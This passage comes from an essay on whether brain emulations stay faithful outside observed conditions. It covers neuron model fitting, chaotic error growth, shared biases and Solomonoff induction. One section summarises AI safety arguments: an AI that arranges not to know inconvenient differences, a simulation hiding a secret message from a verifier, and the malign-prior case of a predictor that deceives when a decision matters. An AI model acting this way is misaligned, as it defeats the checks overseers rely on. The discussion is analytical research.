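Models fitted to noise predicted the other noise current almost perfectly but did badly on the simplest currents in the experiment. Models fitted to steps and ramps did well on all the currents. The other four neurons showed broadly the same pattern.

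Druckmann and colleagues attribute this to the speeds of the channels, some of which open and close within a millisecond while others take hundreds of milliseconds. A ramp raises the voltage so slowly that the fast sodium channels have largely shut down before the first spike, so a fit to ramps contains little information about them. Noise never stays at one voltage long enough to open the slow channels properly. A step activates the fast channels with its sudden start and the slow ones with its long plateau. Adding more ramps to the fit improved predictions for other ramps but not for steps.

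This is a problem for anyone who plans to fit an emulation to recordings of ordinary life. The noise currents were the most lifelike stimuli in the experiment, and models fitted to noise would have scored almost perfectly if tested only on noise. Their errors in modelling the slow channels would have appeared only when something held the neurons at an unusual voltage for a while, as a seizure might. Druckmann and colleagues add that even a model that generalises well to one new kind of stimulus may not generalise to another.

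Later work with detailed models supports this caution. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types* reports that models did relatively well on noise currents not used in fitting, and that those with the smallest fitting errors tended to do best. But some models with small errors predicted responses to the noise poorly, and some with large errors predicted them well. In *Experimentally-constrained biophysical models of tonic and burst firing modes in thalamocortical neurons*, researchers fitted models of neurons in the thalamus to responses to current steps, then tested them on current ramps. Most behaved like the real cells, but 1.2% fired repeated bursts that the researchers had never seen in any recording. The researchers rejected these models, but could not have identified the problem without recordings of real cells responding to ramps.

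### Scoring predictions against the neuron's own reliability

A neuron given the same current twice does not fire exactly the same spikes, so a model should not be expected to match a single recording perfectly. A series of public competitions in the late 2000s therefore scored each model relative to how closely the neuron's own responses to the same input matched each other. The 2009 competition, *Quantitative Single-Neuron Modeling*, gave entrants the input for four experiments and part of the neurons' output, and kept the rest for scoring.

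The score starts from a coincidence factor,

Γ = (N_coinc − 2δf N_data) / (½ (N_data + N_model)) × 1/(1 − 2δf)

N_data and N_model are the numbers of spikes from the neuron and the model, N_coinc is the number that coincide to within δ, and f is the neuron's firing rate. *Parameter Estimation of Two Spiking Neuron Models With Meta-Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* gives δ as 4 milliseconds for the 2009 competition. The subtracted term is the number of coincidences expected by chance, so Γ is 0 for a model no better than chance and 1 for a perfect match.

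Suppose a neuron fires 100 spikes in ten seconds, a model also fires 100, and 70 of them coincide. About 8 would coincide by chance, so Γ is (70 − 8)/100 divided by 0.92, or about 0.67. If Γ between two recordings of the neuron is 0.75, the model's final score is 0.67/0.75, or about 0.90. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for whole emulations similarly allows for the brain's own noise.

Dividing by the neuron's reliability can raise a model's score considerably. In the rules for one challenge, EPFL (2018), which helped run the competitions, gives that reliability as 0.40 to 0.75. A model with a raw Γ of 0.40 could therefore have earned a perfect score on the least reliable recordings. *Experimentally Verified Parameter Sets for Modelling Heterogeneous Neocortical Pyramidal-Cell Populations* instead excludes unreliable neurons. It compares each neuron's recording with a repeat made ten minutes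 later and drops any neuron that scores below 0.75, which removed 13% of the cells. The remaining scores are easier to interpret, but they describe only the more predictable neurons, and an emulation would also need the others.

Good models come close to the limit set by how much recordings of the same neuron differ from each other. In the experiments by Druckmann and colleagues, the best models shared over 90% as many spikes with a recording as two recordings shared with each other. *Parameter estimation of neuron models using in-vitro and in-vivo electrophysiological data* tested a model on 110 sets of recordings from neurons in living animals, and the model came close to the limit for many of the cells.

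Simple models did best in the competitions. According to Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues (2008), the leading entries were versions of the integrate-and-fire model, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when the total reaches a threshold. These versions had one extra variable, for example to make the neuron less excitable after it has fired. No one entered a detailed model in the style of Hodgkin and Huxley in 2009, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How good are neuron models?* (2013), so nobody knows how one would have done. Its many parameters may have been too hard to fit.

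These results are weaker evidence about extrapolation than they seem, because the withheld spikes came from the same experiments as the spikes entrants used for fitting. The competitions therefore tested models only inside the observed range. A model with one extra variable can win such a test even if it has no ion channels and so can't represent a drug blocking them.

### Copying a neuron model with a deep network

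Modellers can also leave out the neuron's biology and train a general-purpose learning program on examples of its inputs and outputs. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) did this with deep neural networks to find out how large a network must be to predict a neuron's spikes to the millisecond. Deep neural networks pass data through layers of simple units and learn the strengths of the connections between them.

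An artificial neural network needed one hidden unit, between its input and output, to reproduce an integrate-and-fire neuron. To reproduce a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex, a network needed seven layers with 128 channels each. This larger network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage on inputs not used to fit it. It scored 0.991 on a measure of spike prediction on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A high score on this measure can still allow many false spikes when real spikes are rare. A neuron that fires twice a second is silent for 998 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so false alarms in 1% of those would add about ten false spikes a second.

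Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors. These are channels at synapses whose current depends on the local voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses over tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptors from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer did as well as the seven-layer network had done on the full model. The smaller network gave almost no weight to synapses on the cell's most distant branches, so without NMDA receptors those synapses had little influence on the cell's firing.

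The researchers describe seven layers as an upper limit because a smaller network might exist that their training failed to find. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight, and *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that performance was close to its maximum with four layers.

The networks also extrapolated. In one test, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a small network on random activity at nine synapses along a single branch, then tested it on the synapses activating one after another at regular intervals, a pattern that random activity would almost never produce. The network's predictions of the peak voltage correlated with the true values at 0.99, compared with 0.86 for an earlier formula. The 2021 version reports that the full-cell network also did well on inputs far outside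 its training data.

This result is encouraging for the replacement devices that Chalmers imagined, which learn a neuron's behaviour by observing it. But the "neuron" in these experiments was itself a computer model, so the network would reproduce whatever that model gets wrong about real cells. A simulated neuron also provides unlimited noise-free training data with every input known, which no living neuron does. And the test inputs differed from the training inputs only in their pattern. To find out what happens without NMDA receptors, the researchers had to remove them from the cell model and train another network, because the first network had no part that corresponded to a receptor.

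### From a cell in a dish to a cell in a brain

In most of these tests on real neurons, the modellers first recorded from the cell they were modelling. The builders of an emulation from a preserved brain could not do this. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy, the usual way of mapping synapses, captures very little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has. Newer methods that keep molecular labels in the tissue may help, but inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure is still an unsolved problem. The builders might have to use average values for each cell type, and the success of individually fitted models is weak evidence of how well averages would work.

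The recordings are also short. Druckmann and colleagues injected currents lasting between 2 and 20 seconds. Hodgkin and Huxley said that their equations covered only the short-term responses of an isolated axon. A nerve that followed the equations would slowly run down, as sodium leaked in and potassium leaked out with nothing to pump them back. This does happen in an isolated axon but not in a living squid, so the equations would have been wrong about the living animal over longer periods.

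The tests in this section also leave out learning. Druckmann and colleagues blocked synaptic input with a drug, and Beniaguev and colleagues copied a cell model whose synapses had fixed strengths. A component model could therefore pass every test with no rule, or a badly wrong one, for how a synapse changes with experience.

The slices of cortex sat in a bath of constant composition at about 34°C. The results therefore do not cover the effects of fever, or of the hormones and neuromodulators that would have reached the same cells inside an animal.

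The experimenters who injected currents also chose the input in advance, so it stayed the same whatever the cell or the model did. In a brain, a neuron's spikes affect other neurons, some of which send signals back to it. A model neuron that fires 5 milliseconds late in one of these tests is marked down for that spike but still receives the correct input for the next one. In an emulation, the late spike gives its neighbours the wrong input, and the signals they send back are soon wrong too.

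## How small errors in the parts affect the whole

Small errors in the component models affect the whole more if the network amplifies them, and less if the network damps them or if errors in different parts cancel out.

### How fast errors grow

Suppose two copies of a system start in nearly the same state and the difference between them changes as e^(λt), where t is time. The constant λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If it is negative, the copies converge, and if it is positive, the system is chaotic.

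A difference that grows exponentially at rate λ takes 13.8/λ to grow from one part in a million to full size, because 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. With an illustrative λ of 10 per second, that takes about 1.4 seconds. Making the starting error a million times smaller would keep the emulation close to the original for only 2.8 seconds. Keeping them close for a minute would require a starting error of about one part in 10^260. No scan could approach this, so if the brain is chaotic at anything like this rate, an emulation cannot follow the original spike for spike.

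### What one extra spike does

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, measured this kind of amplification in living rats. They recorded from neurons in the barrel cortex, which handles touch from the whiskers, and found that one extra spike in a neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. From this they calculated that the voltage of a cortical neuron must vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, because the timing of individual spikes would be too unreliable.

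A modeller can rewind a simulation and run it again with one spike removed, which nobody can do with a living brain. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) used a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. The researchers saved the model's complete state and resumed it twice, changing only the random numbers that represented molecular noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as in two unrelated runs.

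They then fixed the random numbers, which made the model deterministic, and added a single spike. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a pulse of current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had the same effect.

In another version, each neuron received a recording of its earlier input, so its errors could not return to it through the network. An extra spike then caused only a small disturbance that soon died away. A component model can therefore look stable when tested alone with a fixed input and still contribute to rapid divergence in a network.

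The size of a disturbance can also decide whether it grows. In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) simulated simplified networks of inhibitory neurons, which make their neighbours less likely to fire. Very small changes to the neurons' states died out, and every relevant Lyapunov exponent was negative. But when the researchers suppressed one spike, the network diverged exponentially from its original course, although its overall firing rate hardly changed. They describe the possible histories of the network as a tangle of narrow tubes. An error dies out unless it pushes the network into another tube, in which case it grows. The tubes halve in width when the number of neurons quadruples, so stability in a small test network is weak evidence of stability in a whole brain.

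Networks with nearly the same firing statistics can differ in how strongly they amplify errors. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) varied how abruptly the voltage of each model neuron rises at the start of a spike. With a sharper rise, far fewer kinds of disturbance grew, and some networks stopped being chaotic. Yet the neurons' firing rates and the irregularity of their spikes stayed almost the same. A model that matched those statistics could still have the wrong shape of spike onset, and so respond wrongly to a disturbance.

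### Errors smaller than the brain's own noise

Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so they require only that an emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. They point out that this noise doesn't stop brains from having meaningful states. Two emulations started from the same scan may soon behave differently, and neither is faulty if the original brain could have behaved either way.

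This standard may be fairly lenient for individual cells. When a spike reaches a synapse between two large pyramidal neurons, the synapse releases transmitter only about half the time in a slice of tissue, and perhaps 10% of the time in a living animal. Nolte and colleagues found that an additional source of random noise made their network diverge faster only if it moved a neuron's voltage by more than about 1 millivolt.

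An emulation has less room for error where the brain is precise. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from mice feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the neurons' spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the variation between touches was often as low as is theoretically possible. An error that would be harmless in a noisier part of the cortex could be conspicuous here, so a single noise allowance for the whole brain would be too loose in some places.

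Networks can also damp errors. When Nolte and colleagues fed their model cortex the same recorded touch signals on every trial, the whole population's response looked almost identical each time, and a few neurons fired at nearly the same times in each trial. The detailed voltages still diverged as quickly as before. In *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex*, Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues (2018) explain the variability of sensory cortex by stable activity around a single pattern that depends on the stimulus. It is therefore not settled how much of this variability is due to chaos.

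Some damping may be selective. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, a 2021 modelling study, describes a circuit that prepares movements. After a disturbance, the circuit corrects the errors that would affect the coming movement and leaves others alone, which is consistent with experiments on mice trained to lick in a chosen direction. An emulation might therefore tolerate large errors that don't affect behaviour, but it would need to copy the correcting circuit well enough to correct the rest.

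The noise standard also changes what we can learn from an emulation. A woman asked her own name will give the same answer even if her individual neurons spike slightly differently. If she is undecided about a job offer, those small differences might tip her either way, and a single run of her emulation would show only one possible choice. To predict her choice, we would have to run the emulation many times from the same state and count how often it gives each answer.

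### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose the modelled strengths of 10,000 synapses onto a neuron are each wrong by about 1%, with each independently too high or too low. The errors largely cancel, so the error in the average strength is about 1% divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.01%. If every synapse is instead 1% too strong, the average is also 1% too strong. The error in the average is then a hundred times larger, although a test of any one synapse would find an error of about the same size in both cases.

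Shared errors can also pass the noise standard over a short period and fail it over a longer one. If a spike arrives at each of 10,000 synapses, and each has a 10% probability of releasing its transmitter, an average of 1,000 will release it, with a typical variation of 30. A model that sets every probability 1% too high, at 10.1%, will average 1,010. The extra 10 releases are well below the noise. After 100 such volleys, the brain would average 100,000 releases with a typical variation of 300, but the model would average 1,000 more. A claim that an error is below the noise therefore needs to specify the number of cells and the length of time.

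Many likely errors in an emulation would affect multiple parts in the same way. For example, one wrong constant in the model of a cell type affects every cell of that type. Wiring errors can also be biased in one direction. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) cite a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain in which manual checks suggested that some synapses were missing. They warn that such errors could distort or erase memories even if rare.

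### Time steps and rounding

A computer can introduce shared errors even when the equations are right. Most simulators advance time in small steps and calculate the state only at the end of each one. In a commentary on *Accelerating spiking neural network simulations with PymoNNto and PymoNNtorch*, Plesser (2024) investigated why one simulator, NEST, consistently produced fewer spikes than several others running the same model. The others used the forward Euler method, which treats the rate of change at the start of a step as constant until the end. With steps of 1 millisecond, this gave 10.92 spikes per second for an unconnected neuron instead of the correct 9.93. In effect, the method solved the equations for a neuron with two constants about 5% too high.

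Only the NEST simulator solved the stated model correctly. The other simulators shared a method and therefore an error, so a modeller who trusted the majority would have chosen the wrong answer. Trensch and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models with each other has the same weakness.

Rounding can also push every neuron in the same direction. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network*, from 2018, compares NEST with SpiNNaker, a computer designed for simulating neurons. NEST's standard method moves each spike to the next point on its time grid, so its spikes come slightly late. SpiNNaker's come slightly early, probably in part because of how it stores numbers. Trensch and colleagues rebuilt a network of 1,000 neurons on SpiNNaker and found that small deviations in single neurons also showed up in the network's activity. According to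 Linssen and Koene, time steps that are too long can even make neurons fire together when they should not, though this effect fades as the steps get shorter.

Rounding doesn't always do much harm. *Brian2GeNN*, a 2020 paper on running brain simulations on graphics processors, reports a test with 16,000 neurons over ten seconds. With numbers stored in double precision (about 16 significant digits), every spike fell in the same time step on different processors. In single precision (about 7 digits), only nine neurons had any spike that moved by more than one step. This agreement doesn't show that the results were correct, since a method with a built-in bias can produce the same error on every processor.

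Numerical errors are the easiest errors in this section to find, because the search needs no measurements from a brain. Modellers can halve the time step, run the simulation again and compare the average behaviour of the two runs. They compare averages because chaos will change the individual spikes even when the numerical errors are small. Each halving typically doubles the computing time.

### Certifying a brain piece by piece

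In *Faithful simulation*, an Arbital article, Yudkowsky (2016) considers shared errors in an emulation built by an advanced AI. People ask the AI to scan a human brain and run it faster than the original, because they want the conclusions that person would eventually have reached. Yudkowsky accepts that chaos rules out an exact match, so he asks which inexact matches to allow. A tiny systematic skew in how the AI models serotonin, for example, might turn the person into a psychopath.

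An AI told to preserve whatever matters about the brain would have to understand what people value, because some properties of a brain do not matter to anyone. For example, nobody cares whether the number of active synapses at a given moment is odd or even. Yudkowsky therefore looks for a criterion of faithfulness that does not rely on such judgements, but still rules out the serotonin error and allows a simulation much coarser than individual particles.

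He would prefer the AI to certify small pieces of the brain, from single neurons and synapses up to about two interacting cortical columns (small vertical blocks of cortex). The AI could then be confident in the whole without testing whole brains, which might mean creating and ending millions of people. But he warns that local tests can miss a large systematic divergence. A change to one neuron might look unimportant because it is no bigger than random thermal noise, but if the changes to all the neurons push some larger property of the brain in the same direction, their combined effect could be very significant.

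This warning is supported by how hard it is to detect a small bias through testing. Suppose a modelled column is 0.1% too active, and the activity of a real column varies by 3% from trial to trial. A tester would need at least 3,600 trials for the bias to reach twice the uncertainty in the average. After a hundred trials, the column would appear sound, yet the same bias could be present in every column of the emulated brain.

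The serotonin example may be too pessimistic. The most common antidepressants cause a large shared change by slowing the removal of serotonin from synapses throughout the brain, yet they don't turn patients into psychopaths. One reason is that neurons sense the extra serotonin and release less of it. An emulation would have the same protection only if its builders had included that feedback, and they might have missed it in tests at normal serotonin levels.

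Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied with a different standard, under which a model is adequate if its inputs and outputs are hard to tell from those of the real system. One program builds the model, and an equally capable program, the distinguisher, tries to tell the model from the real system. The distinguisher has to learn to detect the differences that matter. The model doesn't have to repeat the brain's exact behaviour, so chaos alone doesn't make it fail.

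Yudkowsky thought this was promising, partly because a similar contest between programs had worked for training neural networks, but he listed three ways it could fail:

1. An AI told to leave no differences that it knows about might, in effect, arrange not to know about the inconvenient ones.
2. If a limited AI can't compare thousands of simulated people with thousands of real brains, its tests on columns might miss small differences between neurons that add up to an 80% chance of schizophrenia.
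3. An equally capable distinguisher might always be able to tell the difference, especially if the simulation is simplified enough to run usefully fast. Every model would then fail, and the test could not separate good ones from bad ones.

Christiano agreed that the third was a big problem for some systems, though not for one whose only output is a single yes or no. In the discussion on Arbital's *Faithful simulation* page, he also raised the opposite problem, that the distinguisher might accept a bad simulation. His deliberately simple example is an output with a secret message hidden so well that no equally capable program can find it.

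The second failure is the most serious for extrapolation because it requires only a shared bias and a budget too small to detect it, not a deceptive AI or a hidden message. More capable distinguishers would help within the observed range, where they can compare the model's behaviour with real behaviour. In a condition that no brain has encountered, they would have no real behaviour to compare it with.

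### Errors that learning stores

Divergence caused by chaos is limited. In the experiments by Nolte and colleagues, the difference between two runs stopped growing once it was as large as the difference between any two runs of that network, and both runs still behaved like the same piece of cortex. An error in a learning rule can cause greater divergence, because each wrong change to a synapse persists and the next one builds on it.

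If a synapse changes 10,000 times and each change is wrong by 1% in a random direction, the total error is typically about the size of one change. If the errors all go the same way, the total is the size of 100 changes. Errors in one direction matter even more when a synapse's strength depends on increases and decreases that nearly cancel. While checking a model with a learning rule, Plesser found that the simulator NEST had been missing about 10% of the increases because of a programming error, which its developers have since fixed. The synapses in that model could only get stronger, so the error only slowed their growth. But suppose a synapse normally has 1,000 increases and 1,000 decreases a day, each of 0.1% of its original strength. If a tenth of the increases were missed, it would lose 10% of that strength every day and reach zero in ten days. In a 16-minute recording, it would lose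 only about 0.1%.

Living neurons have ways to limit such drift, for example by adjusting all their synapses together when their firing rate strays too far from normal. An emulation could include these mechanisms, but they work over hours or days, so the builders would need recordings at least that long to check them.

The longest recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed in other organisms were 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the organisms' lifespans. For a person who lives 80 years, equivalent recordings would last between one and ten months. A synapse that weakens by 1% a year because of a slightly wrong rule would lose less than 0.1% of its strength in a month, far too little to notice against its normal variation, but more than half over 80 years.

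Testing the emulation at intervals would reveal large changes, but not what had caused them. Linssen and Koene expect people's desires and personality to shift simply because they no longer have their bodies, and suggest testing an emulation soon after it starts so that this shift does not confuse the comparison with the original person. But an early test can't reveal slow drift. If testers found ten years later that the emulation had become less patient, they would have to decide whether its learning rule was wrong or its experiences had changed it. Even if the original person were still alive, she would be an imperfect guide, because she would have lived a different life for those ten years.

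## Why a good fit to observations leaves other conditions open

Builders could also emulate a mind without modelling the brain's parts. They would record the brain's inputs and outputs, perhaps with some of the activity in between, and train a general-purpose program until its predictions matched the recordings. They would not have to understand a synapse or decide which level of detail is closed. Language models that imitate particular people are a crude version of this, trained on text alone. Confidence in the result depends on how well it fits the recordings, which modellers usually measure with a held-out test that compares the model's predictions with recordings not used to build it.

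### Learning a brain from its activity

In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) proposes doing this for whole animals. His emulators are artificial neural networks that learn to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour from its earlier brain activity, behaviour and stimuli. They need not contain anything that corresponds to a neuron or a synapse. He argues that because they model brain activity as well as behaviour, they implicitly capture the causes of the behaviour. But accurate predictions don't establish that a network's internal dynamics match the brain's, which Sandberg and Bostrom's definition requires.

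Mitelut measures an emulator's capacity by how accurate its predictions are, for example on held-out data, and expects accuracy to improve with more data and finer recordings. He calculates that recording 15 rodents continuously for two years, at 128 places in the brain and 1,000 times a second, would yield about 100 trillion numbers. That is similar to his estimate of the training data for GPT-4, a large language model. The comparison overstates how much the recordings would contain, since two readings a millisecond apart are often nearly the same. Most of the two years would also be ordinary days in a cage, so the later months would add data within the observed range without extending it much.

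Mitelut supports the theory with evidence from electrical stimulation. Surgeons who stimulate the brain of an awake patient can produce emotions, images or an urge to move. Mitelut infers that a mental state depends on the brain activity that directly causes it, and not on what caused that activity. This is plausible, but it doesn't help much with prediction. The electrode disturbs the patient's brain crudely, and the brain's own synapses determine what activity follows. An emulator has to predict that activity without the patient's brain, even for stimulation outside its observed range.

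Mitelut also cites the universal approximation theorem to suggest that a network's architecture doesn't matter if the network is expressive enough and has enough data. In its usual form, the theorem guarantees that some large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to within any chosen tolerance. It doesn't constrain what the network does outside that region. Mitelut presents his theory as a set of conjectures, and says that only experiments can show whether emulators of this kind are practical.

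Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, relied on fit for a different purpose, to give an exact mathematical definition of a goal for a powerful AI. His definition refers to what a person would decide after thinking for a very long time with enormous computing resources. To specify the person without first understanding the brain, he proposed recording someone's inputs and outputs and considering all the programs that fit the record, with more weight given to shorter programs. Those programs then define how the person would respond to inputs outside the record. He didn't think this goal was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences.

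His proposal depends entirely on extrapolation. The record might cover a few weeks of ordinary life or laboratory tests, but the hypothetical person deliberates for far longer than anyone has lived, in surroundings no one has experienced.

### Solomonoff's bound

The preference for short programs goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a general method of prediction in the 1960s. The method starts with every program that could generate the data or give probabilities for them. It gives each program a weight of 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This starting distribution is called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. Each observation reduces the weight of the programs that gave it a low probability. The method's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

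In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the method makes only a limited amount of error. Suppose the data are a series of 0s and 1s from a random process whose probabilities a program can compute. Let p_t be the true probability that bit t is a 1, given all the earlier bits, and let q_t be the method's prediction. Then

E[ Σ (q_t − p_t)² ] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process, and E is an average over the series that this process might produce.

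The bound holds because the mixture includes the true process with a weight of at least 2^−K. The mixture therefore gives every series at least 2^−K times its true probability, so the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's is at most K ln 2. The average of this logarithm is a sum with one term for each prediction, and each term is at least 2(q_t − p_t)² by a standard inequality. Twice the total squared error is therefore at most K ln 2.

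The right-hand side stays fixed however long the series runs, so the predictions must eventually become almost perfect, even though the method started with no knowledge of the process. If we treat a person as the process, a long enough record might seem to guarantee a good copy.

But the bound limits only the total error, not when it occurs. If the shortest program for a person were a billion bits long, the bound would be about 350 million, and each completely wrong yes-or-no prediction would add 1 to the total. That would allow a wrong answer every second, 16 hours a day, for more than 16 years. Most of those errors could come late, after a change in the person's circumstances.

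The average in the bound is a bigger obstacle. A record of a person contains her inputs as well as her responses, so the "true process" is the person together with whatever supplies the inputs. The bound weights each error by how often that combined process produces the situation in which the error occurs. If somebody feeds the model inputs from a different source, the average covers the wrong histories. The bound does not constrain the model's answer to a question that the original process would never have put to her.

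The cautious woman described earlier might or might not accept an offer of ten copies of herself. Program A makes her cautious in everything. Program B is the same except that she accepts offers of copies, and it is 20 bits longer. Nobody has ever made her such an offer, so the two programs fit her record equally well and keep their starting weights. A has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of B. If only these two programs remain, the method predicts with near certainty that she will refuse, and this confidence comes entirely from A being shorter.

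If B is the true program and someone makes the offer, the method is wrong once. Her acceptance eliminates A, and the next prediction is right. This is consistent with the bound, which assumes that the learner sees what really happens after each prediction. When people use an emulation to find out what she would do in a situation she never enters, no observation can correct it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes an intermediate case, in which people use the universal prior to predict what someone will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. At the end of the year, they can compare the prediction with what the person actually wrote. No such comparison is possible in Christiano's proposal, because the deliberation is hypothetical.

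A preference for simplicity still gives some guidance. Scientists choose simple theories partly because such theories have often worked in new conditions, and program B does look contrived. But a person's history can create exceptions to a simple rule. A woman who grew up as an identical twin might have feelings about copies that nothing else in her record reveals, and the rule that describes her would then be longer than the rule for someone else.

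### Which programs fit a person's record

Christiano had doubts about specifying people this way even before the 2012 proposal. In *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), he considers the possibility that the shortest description of a person's behaviour describes the whole universe, in which case we would learn nothing from it about the person alone.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of three programs that predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room around her, another simulates the whole Earth, and the third simulates the universe from the beginning of time and then finds her in it. Only length affects a program's weight, so the third program's extremely long running time doesn't matter. It might even be the shortest of the three, because the early universe may be easier to describe than a room with a person in it, although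 locating her typing would take many more bits.

All these programs match the record, but they are not equally useful as emulations. A user can give the simulated person in the room a new input by changing what is on her screen. The universe program takes no new input, because it already fixes everything she will ever see. To find out what she would have done with a different input, the user has to change something in the simulated universe, and the record doesn't show how to do that.

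Xu's remaining program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours. According to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Christiano described the worry about such programs in a 2016 blog post. A universe with simple laws takes few bits to describe, and intelligent beings might evolve in it. If they worked out that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make important decisions, they would have a motive to influence the predictions. They could reproduce the observed data exactly until a decision mattered to them, then change the output. The program would need no extra bits for this deception, because the inhabitants would think of it themselves.

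Such a program would pass every held-out test and then fail in the case that mattered, because its inhabitants intended it to. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes might be enough to specify a universe with such inhabitants, while specifying the circumstances of an important decision might take a million. These figures are very rough, but the gap between them is large enough that such universes could compete with more direct explanations.

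Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, first rejected the argument and now takes it more seriously, but he still lists many obstacles. For the argument to work, another universe has to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly and have vast computing power to spare, and its inhabitants have to care a great deal about worlds they can never visit. Each important moment that passes without interference from them also counts against the hypothesis. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

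No real computer can use the full universal prior. One commenter on Wyeth's post prefers a version that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. This version has a similar bound on its errors, and its time limit would usually rule out simulations of whole universes. Another commenter replied that a bound on average error can't exclude a program with goals of its own, since it could predict well for as long as necessary before making one false prediction that helped it. People modelling a brain are unlikely to encounter such a program, but they face a milder version of the same problem whenever training finds a program that tracks the person's circumstances instead of the person. For example, a model of an office worker might predict her mood from the day of the week and fail once she retires.

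### A straight line and a simple machine

Most builders would start with equations from science and use the recordings only to set the parameters. This leaves fewer programs to choose from, but the equations may be slightly wrong. Model discrepancy is the difference that remains between a model and reality even when the model's parameters have their best values.

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, show what can happen if modellers ignore it. Their example is a simple machine that turns effort x into work. The true amount of work is

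0.65x / (1 + x/20)

Without friction, the machine would deliver 65% of the effort as work, and friction takes a larger share as the effort increases. The modeller doesn't know about friction and assumes work is proportional to effort, so the model is a straight line through zero whose only unknown is its slope.

If the modeller fits the line evenly over efforts from 0 to 4, the best slope is about 0.566. The line is then off by at most 0.1 in that range, where the work reaches about 2.2. At an effort of 20, the line predicts 11.3, but the machine delivers 6.5.

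The modeller could not detect the problem from the error bars. Suppose there are 20 measurements, each with a typical random error of 0.1. The usual calculation gives the slope an uncertainty of about ±0.02, which becomes ±0.4 at an effort of 20, so the modeller would predict a value between 10.9 and 11.7 with 95% confidence. With a hundred times as many measurements, the interval would shrink to about a tenth of that width, still centred on 11.3. The calculation assumes that the true relationship is a straight line, so the interval reflects only uncertainty about which line it is. The interval for the slope is also wrong, because it excludes the true efficiency of 0.65.

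A careful modeller with thousands of measurements would notice that the errors follow a curve and might add an x² term, which would greatly improve the fit.

| Formula | Largest error for x from 0 to 4 | Prediction at x = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, 0.65x/(1 + x/20) | 0 | 6.5 |
| Line, 0.566x | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Curve, 0.642x − 0.0254x² | 0.005 | 2.7 |

The curve fits about 20 times better than the line over the tested range, but at an effort of 20 its prediction is nearly as far off as the line's, in the opposite direction. Above an effort of about 25, it predicts negative work. An engineer would reject it for that without new measurements, because she knows something about machines that isn't in the data.

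To account for the discrepancy, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan treat each measurement as the sum of the line, an unknown smooth function δ(x) and random error. *Discrepancy models with GPs*, a course chapter on the method, traces this approach to earlier work by Kennedy and O'Hagan. Including δ makes the predictions correct within the range of the data, but the data can't separate δ from the slope. A slope of 0.65 with a δ that bends downwards gives the same total as a slope of 0.566 with a smaller δ. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recover the true slope only when they add realistic assumptions about δ, which have to come from knowledge of the machine.

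The remedy works even less well for extrapolation. If the slope is 0.65, friction reduces the work done by at most 0.43 units in the tested range, but by 6.5 units at an effort of 20. For the error bars to include the true value, the modeller would have to allow for a discrepancy 15 times larger than any in the data. A modeller who knew about friction might do so, but one who didn't would have no reason to choose 15 over 2 or 100.

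O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, distinguishes physical parameters from tuning parameters. A physical parameter, such as the efficiency of 0.65, has a true value whatever the model. A tuning parameter is whatever number makes the model fit, and it may change with the range of the data. The line's slope is 0.566 when fitted to data up to 4, but about 0.377 when fitted to data up to 20.

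Many parameters in brain models could be either physical quantities or tuning parameters. For example, a neuron's firing rate rises with the current it receives and then levels off. If a model leaves out whatever causes the levelling, fitting it to moderate currents will distort some other parameter, perhaps the density of a potassium channel, to compensate. The fitted density is then a tuning parameter, even though it is named after a physical quantity. Although the model reproduced every recording, it would give the wrong effect for a drug that blocked the channel.

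### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Even with perfect equations, a prediction can remain uncertain because different parameter values may produce the same observed behaviour. Biologists call this degeneracy, and they have studied it closely in the nerve circuits that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters.

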